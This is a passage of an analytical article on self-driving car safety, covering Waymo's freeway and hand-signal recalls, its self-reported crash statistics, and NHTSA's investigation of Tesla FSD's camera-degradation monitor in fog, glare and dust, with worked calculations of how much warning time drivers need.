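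According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. The incidents were rare. In May, the company was providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate, it would have made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, or about 260,000 for each known incident. A test of 10,000 similar trips would have had about a 4% chance of producing any such incidents. Many trips don't use a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip must have been higher.

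Waymo filed a new recall for the closed lanes on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and was still working on a remedy. These reports don't establish whether the June update failed to fix the original fault or a different fault caused the incidents. Hogan concludes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo's cars handle normal roads well but struggle when something unexpected happens. Hogan's reading is reasonable, but it is a journalist's inference, and "unexpected" could describe a rare input, a badly set priority or a missing rule.

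The operating domain also had to shrink much further here than it did for floods. Waymo can map planned roadworks and keep cars away from them, but it can't map a traffic break that a patrol officer starts a minute before the car arrives. An operator that can't predict where a hazard will occur has to exclude every road where the hazard is possible, which in this case meant every freeway.

### Hazards hidden from view

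Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives these details, and a shorter account in The Straits Times agrees with them. Waymo finished updating the software on its whole fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

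By this account, the car had recognized the officer's signal. Once the officer was out of sight, the images showed an ordinary empty intersection, which a monitor that looks for unusual images would not have flagged. The correct command depended on what the car had detected a few seconds earlier. Unlike the F1/10 controllers, Waymo's software may well store earlier readings, but if so, it apparently didn't keep the officer's instruction long enough.

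A blocked view was also a factor in a collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation. Children near a school at drop-off time are an expected hazard, so this collision doesn't by itself suggest a gap in the training data. One question is whether the car was going slowly enough for a street where a child could appear at any moment.

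### What Waymo's crash rates measure

Waymo answers its critics mainly with its crash record, which it compiles and compares with human driving on its own. Potter reported that by November 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. In June, its safety page had put the reduction at 92% for both crashes with serious injuries and crashes with pedestrians, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo's statement that it is 13 times safer around pedestrians, based on 170 million miles, appears to be the same pedestrian figure, since 92% fewer crashes is roughly a thirteenth as many.

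An independent analysis of federal data by the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. The falling rate shows improvement only against Waymo's own past, so it doesn't confirm the claimed advantage over human drivers.

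If the company's figures are right, its cars prevent many injuries, but the figures don't measure how safe the cars are in unusual conditions. If a car drives one mile in 100,000 on flooded roads and is 1,000 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, those miles raise its overall crash rate by only 1%.

Crash rates also leave out violations that don't cause a collision, such as the school bus incidents in the 2025 recall and the 11 closed-lane incidents. In these incidents, the cars broke rules meant to protect children and road workers.

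Restricting the operating domain can affect the comparison too. When Waymo keeps its cars out of floods and off freeways, its average includes fewer difficult miles, while people still drive in those conditions. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, but they would have to match the cars' roads and weather closely for the difference to reflect how well the cars drive.

### Tesla's warnings in fog, glare and dust

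Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. To go with this change, it developed a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation is about this monitor's alleged failure to do so, more than about how FSD steers or brakes.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately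 before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. This also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. Nine may also be an undercount, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

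Light fog may cause covariate shift if the training images contained little of it. In thick fog or direct glare, the image may contain no trace of the object ahead, so more training data would not help. Radar might help in those conditions, as Jalopnik's reporter argues, because fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras.

NHTSA has asked for some of the data needed to distinguish these explanations. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the monitor. It also asks for each version's detection thresholds and numbers of correct, false and missed detections. Few foggy examples and many missed detections in fog would point to poor coverage only for the monitor, because NHTSA didn't request the same counts for the networks that drive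 the car.

In the letter, the agency also asks whether changes that Tesla made to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility increased the number of missed detections. A stricter threshold can have this effect, as it did in the tests of world-model filters.

Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. At that stage, the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not concluded that the monitor was defective. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim and a list of the cars that have the technique.

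### How early a driver needs a warning

Tesla's monitor relies on handover, in which a human driver takes control when the system can't handle a situation. This lets FSD operate in a wider range of conditions than it could alone, but only if the driver gets the warning in time and is paying attention.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers 40 m in that time. On a dry road it needs another 25 m to stop, so the warning has to come at least 65 m, or 3.25 seconds, before the obstacle. On a wet road, where the car needs 50 m to stop, the warning has to come at least 90 m, or 4.5 seconds, before it. With only one second of warning, the car hits the obstacle before the driver starts to brake.

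If fog limits visibility to 50 m, even a perfect detector of stopped vehicles would warn too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle comes into view. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for the length of each part of the delay, from when something first obscures the view to when the monitor recognises it, alerts the driver and switches FSD off.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the letter includes a question about why. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent alert.

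Tesla's advertising may also affect how closely drivers watch the road. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But it has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. The agency also notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

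A Waymo taxi has no driver to warn when its software can't cope. The car can stop or get help from a remote worker, but neither is always safe. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. According to Head Topics, they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand.
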